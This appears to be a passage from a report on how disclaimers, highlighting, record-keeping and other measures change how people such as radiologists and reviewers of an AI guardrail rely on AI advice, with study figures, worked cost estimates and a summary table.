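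Keeping a record of an AI's verdict can make people defer to it more. When the radiologists believed the verdict would stay in the patient's file, they ordered scans for 86.0% of the healthy patients whom the AI had called abnormal, compared with 80.5% when they believed it would be deleted. The difference was statistically significant, though it amounts to about two readings out of 40. They also missed more of the cancers that the AI had called normal, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think radiologists feel safer from lawsuits when they agree with an AI whose verdict is on file.

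This is awkward for AI developers, who need records of what a detector reported in order to find its mistakes. Sánchez favours having clinicians record their reasons whether they accept or reject an AI's recommendation, which would at least stop them from agreeing without explanation. A developer could also have reviewers enter their judgement before they see the detector's result, so that the record is complete but they have no result to defer to. The radiologists in the experiment did neither, so it is unknown whether these changes would offset the effect of the record.

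### What caution costs

People who become more cautious about a tool's mistakes often become more cautious about its correct results. On the logic questions, highlighting cut the use of wrong advice by 18 percentage points and the use of right advice by 14. If those figures held elsewhere, highlighting would improve people's choices only where the AI was wrong in more than 44% of its disagreements with them. For the implied answer, the threshold is about 30%. The drops in the use of right advice on these questions were not statistically significant, so the true thresholds could be much lower. On the jars, though, the implied answer clearly put people off good advice, cutting the share who moved towards a good estimate at all from 91% to 67%.

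Experts may reject sound advice without any prompting. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithmic advice even after being told it was more accurate, and that this tendency was strongest among highly trained experts. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment are a partial exception, because they rated the AI's advice lower but still followed it.

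For a detector, the equivalent loss is a correct flag that a reviewer dismisses. In the worked example, suppose a new scope notice led a distracted reviewer to catch 50% of the failures the detector had cleared, up from 30%. About 12 fewer failures would get through. But if the notice also made the reviewer doubt the detector in general and dismiss more than about 28% of its 42 correct flags, more failures would get through than before.

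More careful work also takes longer. The implied answer nearly doubled the time participants spent on advice about the jars, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate. Highlighting slowed them down too, while the disclaimer made little difference. Ten extra seconds on each of the 9,859 outputs that the detector clears in the worked example would add about 27 hours of reviewing. A company could reduce that time by requiring the extra step only for a random sample, or for the kinds of output most likely to contain failures the detector does not cover.

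Bo and colleagues warn that the disclaimer's effect might not last with long use, because people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. The crowdworkers saw it only four times, in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes. The problem would be far worse for a scope notice on every clear result, which a reviewer in the worked example would see about 170 times for each bad output. Bo and colleagues suggest showing warnings only where errors are especially common. A guardrail's maker could do this by displaying the notice only on material where outside tests have shown the guardrail to be weak, such as agent logs.

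On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than when they had judged it correctly. The disclaimer helped somewhat, since participants who saw it gained less confidence after adopting wrong advice than after adopting right advice. The physicians in Gaube and colleagues' experiment judged their own work better, feeling more confident in correct diagnoses than in wrong ones. If professional reviewers of AI systems resemble these physicians, a company could have a second person check the decisions reviewers feel least sure of.

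The table lists each kind of disclosure or required step with the change in people's decisions. "Not tested" means none of the experiments above made the comparison. None of them varied a guardrail model's scope statement.

| What users received or had to do | Limit disclosed | Measured change in decisions | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | General caution | Took wrong advice on logic questions 44% of the time instead of 56%; no clear gain in judging advice on estimates | Little extra time; fading over months not tested |
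| List of failure types the tool does not cover | Scope | Not tested | Not tested |
| Guardrail model's scope statement, varied between groups | Scope | Not tested | Not tested |
| Overall accuracy figure | Accuracy | Not tested separately; radiologists who had one still followed wrong results | Not tested |
| Accuracy figures by type of case | Accuracy and scope | Not tested | Not tested |
| Training in AI | General limits | Not tested against untrained users; trained physicians scored 14 points lower with flawed advice | Not tested |
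| Uncertain words highlighted | Accuracy | Took wrong advice on logic questions 38% of the time instead of 56% | More time; possibly less use of good advice |
| Notice that the AI has abstained | No prediction for that condition | Less harm overall from wrong predictions | More missed treatments |
| Answer that users must work out | None | Took wrong advice on logic questions 37% of the time instead of 56% | Up to nearly double the time; less use of good estimates |
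| Reporting one's trust in the tool | None | Took wrong advice 34.8% of the time instead of 37.2% | No loss of accuracy |
| Recording one's own judgement first | None | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| AI result deleted instead of kept on file | None | Followed false alarms 80.5% of the time instead of 86.0% | Not tested |
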